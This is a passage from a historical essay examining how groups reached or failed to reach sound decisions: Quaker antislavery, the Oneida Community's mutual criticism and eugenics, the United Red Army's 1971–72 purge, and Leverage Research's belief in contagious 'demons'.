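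The meeting unanimously condemned "Importing, buying, selling or keeping Slaves". It barred members from its business meetings for buying or selling slaves, but did not expel them. It also appointed a committee, which included Woolman, to visit owners at home and persuade them. In 1774 it required masters to free their slaves at the earliest opportunity. The American Battlefield Trust's *Quakers Address the Problem of Slavery* excerpts the minutes of 1776, which record that many had done so and many others had not. Local meetings were to try once more to persuade those who refused, then disown any who still did.

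### What the delay cost

The Quakers may have reached the right answer because their procedure was slow. Somebody like Nayler could no longer carry a crowd with him, but people with a good argument had time to persuade doubters. Soderlund lends this some support, saying that years of patient words and examples won over hesitant owners, which Lay's method could not have done. By comparison, the followers of George Keith, who split from the Philadelphia Quakers, published a thorough condemnation of slavery in 1693. But many later joined the Anglicans, and Frost notes that Keith raised slavery only once in all his tracts against the Friends.

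The Quakers' way of making decisions favoured whatever Friends were already doing, because a change needed general agreement and its opponents had only to withhold theirs. Enslaved people had no part in that agreement, although some owners brought them to worship. A child born into slavery in a Quaker household in 1688 would have been seventy in 1758, when the Yearly Meeting barred buyers and sellers of slaves from its business meetings, and eighty-eight in 1776, when it made refusal to free slaves a ground for expulsion.

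The procedure also gave Quakers no way to distinguish Lay from Nayler. Both claimed that God had shown them the truth, both made a scene in public, and a rule against radical acts might well have stopped them both. They differed in what they said. Anyone could check, without trusting Lay's revelations, whether Quakers who bought prisoners of war were paying for war. The overseers kept members from reading that sort of argument for half a century.

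### Argument, money and war

The arguments against slavery changed little between 1688 and 1758, so they cannot alone explain why the Yearly Meeting accepted them when it did. Brycchan Carey thinks social and economic conditions combined with the Quakers' own discussion of slavery to produce the change.

Money explains the delay fairly well. Frost argues that Fox would have doomed Quakerism in the West Indies and the American South if he had preached abolition, and antislavery did eventually destroy it in much of that territory. Slavery was less extensive around Philadelphia, so giving it up cost Friends there less. Some of the early restrictions had little to do with the slaves' interests. In 1714 the Yearly Meeting wrote to London that the "multiplying" of slaves might be dangerous, and in 1719 it forbade trade in Indian slaves to avoid giving the Indians "occasion of discontent".

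War may explain some of the timing. The decision of 1758 came during the Seven Years' War, and Friends Journal reports that the minute mentioned war and bloodshed. The minutes of 1776 included instructions to take no part in the Revolutionary War and a request that Friends consider slavery in the light of an "awful and alarming Dispensation". Friends who saw war as God's punishment would have had reason to look for the sin behind it. But the overseers stopped suppressing antislavery writing in 1753, the year before the fighting began, and Woolman had written his essay some years before that, so war more likely sped up the change than started it.

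The membership was also changing. Soderlund dates the reformers' control of the Yearly Meeting to the early 1750s, so new leaders account for part of the shift. According to RedeemTV's *Seeking freedom*, most Quaker slaveholders around Philadelphia in the 1760s left for other churches rather than free their slaves. "Most" may be too strong, since the committee of 1776 still found many slaveholders in membership. Even so, some of the unanimity came from dissenters leaving, as it had in Münster. But the Quaker reformers had spent decades giving slaveholders good reasons to free their slaves before anybody left.

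By 1784 every yearly meeting in North America had forbidden members to own slaves. Soderlund thinks the reformers won only after diluting their aims to attract support. Probably none of them regarded black people as their social equals, and the movement they left to later abolitionists was gradualist, paternalistic and segregated.

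## The Oneida Community, 1848–1881

The Oneida Community was a Christian commune in central New York whose members shared their property and, for about thirty years, regarded every man in the community as married to every woman. From 1869 they also tried to breed better human beings. They peacefully gave up group marriage in 1879 and turned the commune into a company in 1881. Unlike the Quakers, who submitted individual inspiration to the judgment of the meeting, Oneida's roughly three hundred members deferred to the inspiration of John Humphrey Noyes, a Dartmouth graduate who had studied theology at Andover and Yale.

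### From the Second Coming to complex marriage

In 1834, at twenty-two, Noyes announced that he was free from sin. He described a mystical experience after which he knew that "my heart was clean" (Ross 1974, *The Kingdom of God Has Come*), and people called him a madman. He also had a theological argument. Most Christians were waiting for Christ to return, but Noyes held that Christ had already returned in spirit in AD 70, when the Romans destroyed the Temple in Jerusalem. If so, full redemption was available at once, and a believer could live without sin in this life. People who thought this possible called themselves Perfectionists.

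Noyes then reasoned that if the kingdom of heaven had begun, its rules had replaced human ones. Jesus had taught that in the resurrection people neither marry nor are given in marriage. Noyes took this to mean that people in heaven had sex but not exclusive marriages. He thought that keeping a spouse to oneself was selfish in the same way as keeping one's money to oneself, and that sinless people would do neither. He called his alternative "complex marriage."

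The Shakers, another communal sect of the period, drew the opposite conclusion from the same verse and gave up sex. So the verse isn't enough to support Noyes's conclusion, which depends mostly on the premise that exclusive love is selfish. This premise is weak. Someone who hoards food leaves less for others, but it isn't obvious that a man who loves only his wife takes anything from his neighbours. Noyes applied the premise consistently, though, even to parents. The community disapproved of a special attachment between mother and child, which it called "stickiness".

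Complex marriage would have produced many children without birth control. Noyes distinguished the social purpose of intercourse from procreation, and taught men to separate the two by withholding ejaculation. This "male continence" kept births low for two decades. He also favored it on moral grounds, because he believed unwanted pregnancies oppressed women and harmed the children.

Noyes worked out these ideas with a small group in Putney, Vermont. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Oneida Community Timeline* quotes an 1846 statement in which seven followers, including his wife and a sister, submitted to him "in all things spiritual and temporal". They could appeal from his decisions "only to the spirit of God", so a member who disagreed with him had to claim that God also disagreed. Hostile neighbours drove the group out, and it settled at Oneida in 1848.

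### Mutual criticism

In mutual criticism, members pointed out one another's faults face to face. The community's 1876 manual, the American Socialist's *Mutual Criticism*, traces the practice to a secret society of would-be missionaries that Noyes had joined at Andover. Another former member of the society, John Vinton, recalled that his turn had come once in twenty months and that "once was enough for a life-time".

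At Putney, a member who wanted criticism volunteered at a meeting. The others studied his character until the next meeting, when each in turn named everything they found objectionable. He had to listen in silence, except to correct obvious factual errors. At the following meeting, they gave him a round of compliments to ease any soreness. Every member went through this in the winter of 1846–47.

By the 1870s a standing committee at Oneida did most of the criticising. The community chose the committee's members and replaced them every three months. People applied when they wanted criticism, and there seems to have been no fixed timetable. An applicant could choose his own critics or invite the whole community to join in. Other members advised those who seemed to need criticism to submit to it, and in "extreme cases of disobedience" the community or its leaders criticised people who hadn't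 asked. Noyes was the only member exempt from criticism.

The sample criticisms in the manual are often shrewd and sometimes petty. Eight critics told a Mr. B. that he was upright and warm-hearted but broke promises and always left his accounts in disorder. A Miss E. laughed too much, especially at other people's mishaps. A young man called J. had complained that the community had not sent him to college. One critic replied that the community had cured him of tobacco, which had nearly taken him to hell, and that college would have made him worse. J. may have had a fair grievance about how the community spent its money, but his complaint was treated as evidence about his character.

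Many members wrote that criticism relieved them, and several compared it to a bath. One, G. N. M., brooded for days over a remark he thought unjust, then decided it had been the truest part of the session. He concluded that the temptation to resist a criticism was usually a sure sign that it was accurate, a rule that would treat an innocent person's resentment as evidence against him. These testimonials come from a manual that urged churches, schools and families to adopt the practice, so they would be unlikely to include anyone whom it had simply hurt. An outsider whose account Sacred Texts reproduces thought the plain speaking "astonishing and often exasperating".

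The community also used criticism as medicine. In the 1860s, 112 members caught diphtheria and five died. The survivors credited their recovery to a treatment of ice and criticism, and counted fifty-nine clear cases treated this way without a death. They had no untreated patients for comparison, and the ice or a milder phase of the epidemic might explain the result.

A century later the United Red Army, a Japanese revolutionary group, killed members in the name of self-criticism, and Leverage Research, an American research group, held "debugging" sessions. Oneida had some safeguards. Members could usually choose their critics, the committee changed too often for anyone to settle into the job, and the manual warned critics against using sessions to vent grudges.

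### Ascending fellowship

Noyes taught that people improved by keeping company with those spiritually above them, which the community called ascending fellowship. The idea sounds harmless in the American Socialist manual, where critics credit one man with a strong desire for the company of his superiors and warn that another man's loss of self-respect has led him into "descending fellowship".

In practice, ascending fellowship also governed sex. Older men initiated girls into complex marriage by having sex with them, often soon after puberty, and older women did the same with boys. Noyes initiated many of the girls himself. This was sexual abuse. It was justified in doctrine as a spiritual benefit to the young, and Noyes's authority protected it from challenge.

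Sexual proposals came through a third person, and in principle anyone could decline one. But unlike adult converts, who had chosen to accept Noyes's premises, the young had grown up among people who ranked their elders above them. A girl who preferred a boy her own age was showing exclusive love, which everyone around her called selfish.

The manual does not mention this side of ascending fellowship. Williams (2008) argues that members deliberately managed how they appeared to outsiders, which is a reason to be careful with anything they wrote for the public.

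### Stirpiculture

Noyes called his breeding programme stirpiculture, from the Latin *stirps*, meaning a stock or stem. His *Essay on Scientific Propagation* begins with Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates gets Glaucon to admit that he breeds his dogs and birds from the best, and suggests that the same applies to human beings. Darwin had since shown how far selection could change plants and animals, and Francis Galton had argued that talent runs in families. Noyes concluded that humanity could improve itself by choosing who became parents, and therefore had a duty to do so.

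Galton had stopped short of that conclusion. He thought arrangements like those of ancient Sparta were too "alien and repulsive to modern feelings" to be worth discussing. Noyes accused him of sinking into "the meekest conservatism" and attributed such hesitation to timidity. Noyes did not consider whether the repulsion might be evidence that something was wrong with the plan.

The argument also leaves open what counts as a better person, a question that modern proposals for cognitive enhancement raise too. Noyes himself quotes Darwin's observation that domestic breeds are adapted "to man's use or fancy" and not to their own good. A breeder of racehorses knows what he wants a horse for, but with people somebody has to decide which qualities to breed for. At Oneida that was Noyes, who ranked spiritual qualities first, then intellectual, moral and physical ones. He believed that parents could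 pass on the spiritual progress they had made in their own lifetimes. Since everyone regarded him as the most spiritually advanced member, these criteria also made him the best candidate for fatherhood.

Hilda Herrick Noyes, a physician, and George Wallingford Noyes later described the programme in a paper in *Eugenics, Genetics and the Family* (1923), the Second International Congress of Eugenics' volume. Early in 1869, thirty-eight young men and fifty-three young women signed pledges. The men offered themselves for any "combinations" John Humphrey Noyes might think desirable and claimed no rights. The women gave up more, resolving that they did not belong to themselves "in any respect", but first to God and second to Noyes "as God's true representative". They also promised that, if he judged them unfit, they would give up all desire to become mothers and be "martyrs to science".

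At first an informal group of leading members chose the parents, and Noyes had the most say. In January 1875 the community appointed a committee of six men and six women. Noyes's son Theodore, a Yale-trained doctor who doubted his father's religion, led it and gave more weight to physical health, so the standard for choosing parents changed with the person in charge. Over about fifteen months the committee received fifty-one applications from would-be parents and vetoed nine. It tried to find an acceptable partner for anyone it turned down, and sometimes proposed matches. The older leaders then took over the selection again.

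By 1879 the programme had produced fifty-eight living children and four stillbirths. The forty fathers were on average twelve years older than the forty-one mothers. Thirty of the men had one child each, and the other ten had twenty-eight between them. Noyes fathered nine, more than any other man.

Mothers looked after their babies at first. Once a child could walk, the Children's House took over during the day, and later full time. Parents and children could visit each other. *The Oneida Community* (Klee, 2021) lists memoirs by two of the children, Pierrepont Noyes and Corinna Ackley Noyes.

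### Were the children healthier?

Few of the children died young. By September 1921, when the survivors were between forty-one and fifty-one, six of the fifty-eight had died. One was hit by a train and another crashed an aeroplane in the First World War. Hilda and George Noyes calculated from American death rates of 1870 that about forty-five deaths would have been expected by then.

That figure makes the programme look too successful, because death rates fell sharply during the children's lifetimes. At the 1910 rates for rural America, the expected number of deaths drops to about twenty. Six is still far fewer, but neither table describes a group that lived as these children did. They had good food and nursing, and the Children's House kept out epidemics. More than two-fifths of the gap between six deaths and the forty-five expected at 1870 rates comes from the first five years of life,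 when care and quarantine probably matter most. One child died in those years, compared with nearly eighteen expected.

A fair test would compare the planned children with others who grew up in the same building at the same time but whose parents had not been selected. The closest comparison in the paper is with forty-four children born at the community before the programme began. They did much worse than the planned children, with twenty-seven deaths against about thirty-three expected from the 1870 rates. Selection might explain the difference, but so might wealth, because the community spent more than it earned until 1855 and was making over $47,000 a year by the time of the breeding programme. The two changes came too close together to separate their effects. The earlier children were also older by 1921, so they had had more time to die.

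Hilda and George Noyes called their account tentative and thought specialists, preferably with no connection to the experiment, should make a precise assessment. They also measured mostly survival, a physical quality, and John Noyes had ranked physical qualities last. Their figures don't show whether the children were more spiritual than other children.

### The end of complex marriage

Noyes's authority weakened in the 1870s. Many of the younger members had not gone through the conversion that brought their parents to Oneida, and some wanted ordinary marriages. In 1877 Noyes tried to make Theodore his successor, but the members would not follow a sceptic, and the arrangement lasted less than a year. A faction around James Towner, a lawyer who had joined in 1874, disputed Noyes's right to decide who sexually initiated the young, which does not show that it wanted to protect them from the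 practice.

Clergymen outside the community were also campaigning against it. John Mears, a Presbyterian minister who taught at nearby Hamilton College, had attacked it for years, and early in 1879 he and other clergy met in Syracuse to plan action. That June Noyes fled to Canada by night, apparently afraid of prosecution over his sexual relations with under-age girls. From there he advised the members to give up complex marriage in deference to public opinion. They did so on 28 August 1879, and many soon married.

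The community became a joint-stock company on 1 January 1881. Men and women received shares on the same terms, according to the property they had brought and the years they had spent in the community. The company gave some unmarried mothers a small extra allowance, paid for the upkeep of children under sixteen, ran a free school for them, and gave former members and their children preference in hiring. Hilda and George Noyes, writing for eugenicists forty years later, said only that the reasons for the break-up "need not here be detailed".

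### Why they could stop

Members could give up group marriage without losing their homes or their work, partly because the community had businesses to support them. The history *Oneida* describes its trade in traps the community had invented, along with preserves, travelling bags and silk. Silverware production began later and continued after the commune ended. The company that succeeded the commune started with about $550,000 in net assets.

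The businesses also tied the community to its neighbours. Members did all their own work until 1863, then began to hire outsiders. According to the Oneida Community Mansion House, the silk works at the Wallingford branch in Connecticut had forty-three employees in 1873. Neighbours who earned wages from the community had a reason to tolerate it, and many in the area did, even while clergy from further away called for action against it.

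The community also sent some of its young men to university, including Theodore. He was one of several doubters who stayed at Oneida and helped run the community, whereas Münster had driven its doubters out.

Noyes also made it easier for the members to give up complex marriage. They had promised to obey him, so when he told them to stop, they didn't have to choose between their faith and their safety. They had suspended the practice once before, in 1852, but resumed it the same year, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project. The second suspension lasted, probably because by 1879 many of the young members wanted it anyway and Noyes was no longer there to reverse it.

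## The United Red Army purge, 1971–1972

In the winter of 1971–72, about thirty Japanese revolutionaries who called themselves the United Red Army gathered in mountain huts in Gunma prefecture, north-west of Tokyo, to become better communists. Many were students or former students. By mid-February they had killed twelve of their own members, most of them during what they called help. Members criticised one another face to face, a practice also used at Oneida, where it did not lead to killings.

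The sociologist Patricia Steinhoff (1992), in *Death by Defeatism and Other Fables*, reconstructed the purge from six autobiographical books, the records of two group trials, and interviews with survivors, some of them in prison. She argues that normal people carried out the purge through "very ordinary social processes", and that calling them monsters explains nothing. Many of her witnesses had taken part in the violence and had reason to blame the situation. But people seldom falsely claim to have beaten a friend who was tied to a post, so the events themselves are fairly certain.

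### Two factions in hiding

The Red Army Faction, or Sekigun, drew bright students from good universities. It hijacked an airliner to North Korea in 1970 and robbed banks and post offices in 1971. The police had been pursuing the group since 1969, when they surrounded a mountain inn where members were practising with pipe bombs and arrested fifty-three people, as Steinhoff recalls in Néojaponisme's 2007 interview *Dr. Patricia Steinhoff 3*. By mid-1970 its original leaders were under arrest or abroad, and Mori Tsuneo (family name first) had taken over.

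The Revolutionary Left had more working-class members and many women. Its leader, Nagata Hiroko, was a licensed pharmacist. The group had stolen guns from a shop but could hardly support its members in hiding, while Sekigun had plenty of stolen money but too few guns. The two groups announced their union in July 1971 and met for joint training in the mountains in December. By then, nine of the ten most wanted people in Japan belonged to one or the other.

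Mori led the combined group, although Nagata brought in roughly twice as many followers. Student leftists prized people who could produce a theory for any situation, and Steinhoff thinks Mori was better at this than Nagata.

### From criticism to beatings

At the joint training session, Nagata criticised Toyama Mieko, the only woman from Sekigun, for her feminine manner. Sekigun, unlike the Revolutionary Left, was not used to this sort of criticism. Toyama said nothing, which was the polite response, but her silence made Nagata angrier. Mori conferred with his colleagues in the kitchen, then announced that everyone would have to undergo *kyōsanshugika*, or "communization".

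By the end of the month his argument went roughly like this. Bourgeois students can't make a revolution until they have remade themselves as communists. To do that, they must examine themselves completely, guided by their comrades' criticism. Anyone who keeps failing lacks the will to succeed. Comrades should help one another, and beating someone may help when words don't.

Members welcomed the first part, since they had come to the mountains hoping to change. But Mori never said what a communized person would be like. He called the self-examination a *sōkatsu*, which on the Japanese left normally meant a group's review of its own situation, ending in a decision about what to do next. An individual making a sōkatsu had no such decision to reach and could not tell when it was finished. Most members thought they would complete theirs easily. People searched their memories for bourgeois thoughts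 and often confessed to trivial sexual ones, which their critics then treated as serious. Mori judged progress largely by demeanour. He also ruled that nobody he had told to make a sōkatsu could leave before completing it, so that defectors would not give away the camp's location.

The first penalties were mild. Three Sekigun members, for example, had to reflect on their faults during extra rifle drill. In late December, at the Revolutionary Left's cabin, Mori picked out two of Nagata's followers, Katō Yoshitaka and Kojima Kazuko. They began at a table with writing materials. Mori found them slow, so he separated them, made them sit on their knees and stopped their food. One night Kojima announced that Katō had molested her while they slept side by side. Mori ordered the others to beat them both. He and Nagata blamed Kojima for sleeping next to Katō, and thought both should have been concentrating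 on their faults.

The beatings drew more sexual confessions from Katō and Kojima. Mori took these as further proof that the two had not understood communization. He also concluded that beating worked, because it had brought out things that milder treatment had not, and he declared that the group had reached a "new level". The others tied Katō and Kojima to the cabin's posts on his orders.

Neither faction rejected violence on principle, and rival student groups were already beating one another with iron pipes, supposedly to make their victims reflect on their mistakes. Some members still hesitated to beat their comrades. Nagata urged them to join in, and Mori made it doctrine that taking part in a comrade's beating was essential to one's own communization. He told members who felt uneasy about the beatings that they were weak, whereas John Woolman had trusted his unease about slavery.

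### Death by defeatism

Mori decided that another member, a small and physically weak man named Ozaki, needed toughening. He made Ozaki box Sakaguchi Hiroshi, who was Nagata's husband and much stronger. Over the next two days, members kept Ozaki tied to a door post and beat him on and off. At one point he thanked Mori for beating him, and Mori and Nagata took this as an attempt to win favour. On New Year's Eve, Mori saw no fighting spirit in him and ordered another beating, aimed at his stomach. A while later the central committee, the group's inner circle, found him dead.

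Nobody had expected Ozaki to die, although several of the women were nurses. Mori talked briefly with a colleague, then announced that Ozaki had suffered *haibokushi*, or "death by defeatism", meaning that he had died of shock on realizing that he could not achieve communization. Everyone present had hit Ozaki, so if the explanation was false, they were murderers. Steinhoff concludes from the confession Mori later wrote in prison that he was deceiving himself as well as the others, and that he was as frightened as they were but better at rationalizing.

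Steinhoff thinks the group could still have stopped at this point, and that the members would have been relieved. After that, each death made it harder to admit that the theory was wrong. On New Year's Day, members would have had to admit that they had helped kill one friend for nothing, and each later death added another. A member who agreed that Ozaki had died of weakness had also accepted that his own death would be explained the same way. Since he could not leave, his only hope was to succeed where Ozaki had failed. No one who was told to make a sōkatsu ever did so to Mori's satisfaction. This should have counted heavily against the method, but under the theory every failure was the victim's fault.

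More Sekigun members arrived in time to hear the explanation of Ozaki's death. Mori saw that they were afraid and attributed their fear to backwardness. One of them, Shindō, died within a day after similar treatment, and Kojima died of hunger and exposure the day after that. At the meeting about Kojima's death, Toyama, who would also die that winter, said she wanted to become a revolutionary, and then that she did not want to die. Mori counted the second remark as a failure. Nagata asked whether burying the body might help her overcome her fear, and Toyama eagerly agreed. After midnight, she and another newcomer dug the grave while most of the group watched in the snow, and she suddenly began hitting the corpse. The leaders then had everyone there hit Kojima's face to change an expression that supposedly looked defiant.

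Two members of the central committee objected. After the third death, Yamada Takashi angrily told Mori that confronting people with death did not seem to turn them into revolutionaries. Mori replied that a true revolutionary could overcome any physical limit by uniting spirit and body. Yamada gave way, and the theory now implied that a good enough communist would survive any torture. After five deaths, Sakaguchi said he was sick of it all and wanted to leave the committee. The others treated this as a plea for attention and talked him out of it. Both men raised their objections only inside the committee, so the ordinary members had no sign that their leaders disagreed.

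The violence got worse as the victims came to look less human. Members left them tied to posts and trees in freezing weather, and smashed the legs of people who confessed to fantasies of escape. In two cases the group gave up on reforming the accused, held makeshift trials and sentenced them to death. Members stabbed them with knives and ice picks and then strangled them. By late January eleven people were dead and a twelfth lay dying, tied up in the snow.

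### Ordinary people or a bad leader

Steinhoff's explanation combines processes found anywhere, such as blaming the victim, with Japanese habits. Members deferred to formal authority, expressed dissent indirectly or by silence, and felt bound to join in wholeheartedly once the group had reached a consensus. In the interview she says Americans would have left. This is hard to test, because the members were hiding in the mountains with people who might kill them for leaving, and few Americans have been in that situation. She also relies on *When Prophecy Fails*, a disputed study of a flying-saucer group, but her argument doesn't depend on it, because guilt and the fear of being next would have been enough to keep people beating their friends.

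The group's earlier history is a bigger problem for Steinhoff's account. She describes communization as "a relatively innocent game" at the start. But according to *Terror in Japan*, a Nippon.com account written for the fiftieth anniversary of the siege that followed the purge, the Revolutionary Left had killed two members in August 1971 for running away from its first mountain base. Killing their comrades was a smaller step for people who had already killed deserters than it would have been for ordinary students, and the no-exit rule must have sounded different to anyone who knew about the earlier killings.

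Steinhoff blames Mori more in the Néojaponisme interview than in her chapter. She calls him "a leader who was out of control" and says nobody could stand up to him. She thinks Nagata was an enthusiastic cheerleader and rejects the popular image of her as a demon. The timing supports blaming the leaders, because the group chose no new victims after Mori and Nagata went to Tokyo in early February. But Mori had only one or two Sekigun companions with him when the beatings began, and Nagata's followers could have overpowered him. He sat in front of the group's pile of guns, though nobody used them on a member. His theories mattered only because the others accepted and acted on them.

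The merger made things worse. *Terror in Japan* describes a struggle in which Mori wanted control, Nagata responded by finding fault with Toyama, and Mori retaliated with communization. Steinhoff agrees about the rivalry but thinks Nagata was genuinely shocked by Toyama. Each leader was ashamed when followers looked weak in front of the other faction, which was part of why Nagata backed harsh treatment of her own people. However, the deaths fit poorly with the idea that Mori was trying to eliminate a rival faction. Five of the nine members of his own Sekigun died, compared with seven of about twenty from the Revolutionary Left.

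Police pressure explains why the group was hiding in the mountains and why it feared defectors. One complaint against Katō was that he had talked to the police under interrogation. But police pressure does not explain why the group punished Toyama for her manner or Ozaki for being weak.

Sekigun's other branches had faced the same police, and Steinhoff's *Ideology, Identity and Political Violence in Four Linked Japanese Groups* treats the branches as a natural experiment. Some members had gone to North Korea with the hijackers and others to the Middle East. Takazawa's *How Japanese Student Radicals Became Juche Believers in North Korea* finds disturbing parallels between the purge and the exiles' conversion to North Korean ideology, which also involved self-criticism and mutual criticism. The members in the Middle East formed what became the Japanese Red Army, best known for killing strangers,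 including more than twenty at Lod airport in Israel in May 1972. Sekigun's ideas could therefore lead to several kinds of violence, and something about the mountain camp directed the violence at comrades.

### Who got away

Mori regularly sent members away in twos and threes on group business, sometimes for days, and they came back. He chose people who did not know each other well enough to share their doubts, and never sent lovers or close friends together. Many members were wanted by the police and had no money. Steinhoff also found that escape often did not occur to them. Someone carrying the group's money felt he could not take it, and someone on a mission felt he had to report the result.

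Four people escaped, one after another, and none of them went to the police. *Terror in Japan* says they included the mother of a baby, and that another woman carried the baby down the mountain. By Steinhoff's account, members on errands began to slip away in February, once Mori and Nagata had left and Sakaguchi was in charge.

Uegaki Yasuhiro was the only member to come under serious pressure to make a sōkatsu and survive to describe it. He remembered feeling unfairly harassed, and Steinhoff thinks this resentment helped him see events more clearly than his critics, who had to believe the official explanation to live with what they had done. But his resentment also showed in his face and his work, which gave his critics more to complain about. He believed he would have become a victim if the purge had continued.

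### The siege at Asama-Sansō

In mid-February the police caught Mori and Nagata returning to a campsite that the others had just abandoned. The remaining nine hiked over the mountains to the resort of Karuizawa, where police arrested four at the railway station. On 19 February the last five, led by Sakaguchi, seized a lodge called Asama Sansō and took the caretaker's wife hostage. They held out for ten days against a huge force of riot police and killed two officers and a member of the public. On 28 February the police broke open the building with a wrecking crane, freed the hostage unharmed and took all five men alive. The head of the national police had forbidden his men to shoot them dead because he feared making them martyrs.

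The purge came to light only then. Katō's sixteen-year-old brother, who had been in the lodge with another brother, was the first to talk. The police thought he was hallucinating until they began to dig up bodies. Mori hanged himself in prison on 1 January 1973, and the courts later sentenced Nagata and Sakaguchi to death. In 1975 the Japanese Red Army took hostages in Kuala Lumpur and demanded Sakaguchi's release. He refused to go, saying by telephone that he had decided violence was the wrong way to pursue the struggle.

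Some people on the left had supported the United Red Army until the bodies were found. *Terror in Japan* reports that the discovery made potential recruits reconsider joining, and that the radical groups then declined. Unseen Japan's *Blood on the Snow* makes the stronger claim that pictures of the beaten and mutilated dead ended public support for the mass student movements.

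## Leverage Research, 2011–2019

Leverage Research was a non-profit organisation in Oakland, California, whose staff set out to improve the world by first learning how the human mind works. By late 2018, some of them believed that harmful mental objects, which a few called demons, were spreading between colleagues. Like the United Red Army's members, Leverage's staff spent long hours searching one another's minds for faults, but Leverage killed nobody and people could leave. Some of the staff say they still haven't recovered.

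Leverage grew out of two overlapping movements, the rationalist community and effective altruism. The rationalist community formed around the online forum LessWrong and the Sequences, a set of essays by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on how to think better. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Both movements attract people who will act on an unusual argument if it persuades them. Many rationalists, for example, expect AI to cause human extinction unless somebody prevents it, and some choose their careers accordingly. Rationalist organisations include the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped to found, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

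The two fullest accounts come from writers who are close to their subjects. Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with several groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). Brennan is a rationalist, and some of the interviewees were Brennan's exes or friends. For *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* (2026), Lydia Laurenson persuaded many former staff to speak under their own names and hired professional fact-checkers. She also gave a toast at the wedding of two of her main sources, and thinks she has sensed something "demonic" herself.

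### Anders's plan

Geoff Anders, who founded Leverage in 2011, has a doctorate in philosophy. He showed Laurenson a diagram of a life plan that he says he formed in his teens. It starts with "Answer all philosophical questions" and ends with "Improve the world as much as possible". In between, he would learn to understand individuals, then use that to understand societies. He told funders that the worst problems persist mainly because nobody understands human behaviour well enough. The software billionaire Jaan Tallinn gave him $100,000, and the investor Peter Thiel gave several hundred thousand more.

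The staff moved into a four-storey apartment building by Lake Merritt. *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* (2021), an anonymous LessWrong post by a friend of several members, estimates that half of them lived there. Leverage provided meals and transport and looked after people in mental health crises. Many researchers therefore had their job, home, friends, partner and something like a therapist in one place, and some foreign staff needed the job to keep their visas. Researchers worked in small groups that, according to Brennan, kept their work secret even from one another.

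The anonymous post says that members thought they had the only plan that could save the world, and that it involved taking over the government of the United States or of the world. In the LessWrong discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), someone who spent a couple of months there in 2014 recalls a similar plan, in which members would turn themselves into people like Elon Musk. Laurenson's sources describe a looser place where people chose their own causes, but they confirm the interest in producing exceptional people. In 2017 Anders promised Thiel that within three years Leverage would find or create ten "masters", people who excelled at some discipline.

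If a group is the world's only hope, its members can justify almost any personal sacrifice. Several former staff told Laurenson they had done things they believed were psychologically dangerous, because they cared about one another and wanted Leverage to survive.

### Connection Theory, charting and belief reporting

According to Anders's Connection Theory, people have a few basic goals, and everything they do serves those goals given their beliefs. If so, a bad habit must depend on some belief, and changing the belief should end the habit.

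People used charting to find the belief. A person chose something they wanted to change and drew boxes for the related beliefs and actions, with arrows showing how they were linked. A colleague then helped them examine any belief that looked mistaken. Nevin Freeman, one of the first employees, charted the discomfort he felt when he walked past strangers. He traced it to a belief about how society marks some people as creepy, and discussed that belief with a colleague until he no longer held it. He felt waves of relaxation and was noticeably less anxious in public afterwards.

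In belief reporting, a person firmly resolved to tell the truth and then stated what they "really" believed. Brennan gives the example of someone who reports that they do not love their partner, and breaks up with them, when they were only irritated at the time. The reasoning would be:

1. If I sincerely try to report what I believe, the report is true.
2. I have just reported that I don't love my partner.
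3. So I don't love my partner, and I should not stay with someone I don't love.

The first premise is wrong because resolving to be truthful stops people from lying but not from being mistaken about themselves. Someone who is annoyed may sincerely report the annoyance as a settled fact. Asking again a week later would have been an easy way to check.

Anders defended trusting this kind of evidence by asking a colleague, Tyler Alterman, to imagine taking a pill and floating off the ground for five minutes, then taking another and floating again. Alterman, he argued, would not need a randomized trial to know that the pills worked. That is true of levitation because people never float without the pill, but anxious people have good days without any treatment. One researcher charted her beliefs about her cluster headaches in 2016 and told Laurenson eight years later that the headaches were much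 better. The charting may have helped, but such headaches can also ease without it, and she had no way to tell which had happened.

### How the demons became real

In 2015 a funder introduced some of the staff to an energy healer, and Alterman recalls colleagues weeping and shaking at the healer's session. In 2017 the same funder sent a visiting lecturer who taught bodywork, which most of them had never heard of. Practitioners touched another person, often lightly, and paid attention to what came into their own minds. Sometimes two people reported the same image. Anders once pictured a warehouse with conveyor belts while his hand was on a colleague, and two others exclaimed that they had found the warehouse too.

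Bodywork also seemed to make people ill. In July 2018 Emily Crotteau, one of its most skilled practitioners, called a safety meeting, where colleagues reported panic attacks, paralysis, rashes and tinnitus. She wanted to slow the research down. She says Anders rebuked her for making people less willing to experiment. Anders told Laurenson he had thought Crotteau and her friends were trying to monopolise bodywork.

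According to Brennan, researchers came to believe that mental processes could pass from one mind to another through microexpressions (tiny, brief movements of the face) and other unconscious signals. They first used "demons" as a metaphor for these processes, and over time many came to think the occult was real. Others preferred the term "intention objects". Beliefs varied a good deal even within a single research group, but the reasoning went roughly like this:

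1. People influence one another without noticing it.
2. So a pattern of thought or feeling can pass from one person to another.
3. Some of the things people sense in their own minds came from somebody else, and seem to have a will of their own.
4. These objects are contagious, and a colleague might spread them by accident or on purpose.
5. A person can carry one without sensing it.

The first step is true, and the second is plausible, since most people have caught a friend's bad mood. In the third, a person treats a vivid image as something that came from outside. The fifth does the most damage because people can't clear themselves by saying they feel nothing. Colleagues told Tee Barnett, who joined in 2018, that he was passing objects to them whether or not he could sense it. They asked him to stop seeing a good friend, but he refused and left his research group.

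In another case, three women separately told Crotteau that they had dreamt of being raped or sexually harmed by a figure resembling one of their colleagues. She and others wondered whether the colleague was unconsciously causing the nightmares, and asked the colleague about it. This was a reasonable precaution only if one person could unconsciously cause another's nightmares.

Some of Nevin Freeman's colleagues thought they could read information from a person several feet away. He proposed a simple experiment in which the person would be behind a wall and the reader would be asked only whether anyone was there. The colleagues brought him examples they considered proof, but he could always think of some ordinary way they might have got the information.

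In late 2018, during what members called the Intention War, the subgroups became very afraid of infection. James Dama, who had a doctorate in chemical physics, modelled the objects as a virus and set up a clearing house for reports of contagion. Brennan writes that factions fought each other through occult rituals, and that people had to accommodate each other's beliefs about demons even when deciding whose turn it was to get groceries. On 30 June 2019 Anders told the staff that the organisation had "ceased to fulfill its function", and almost all of them left.

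### What former staff agree on and what they dispute

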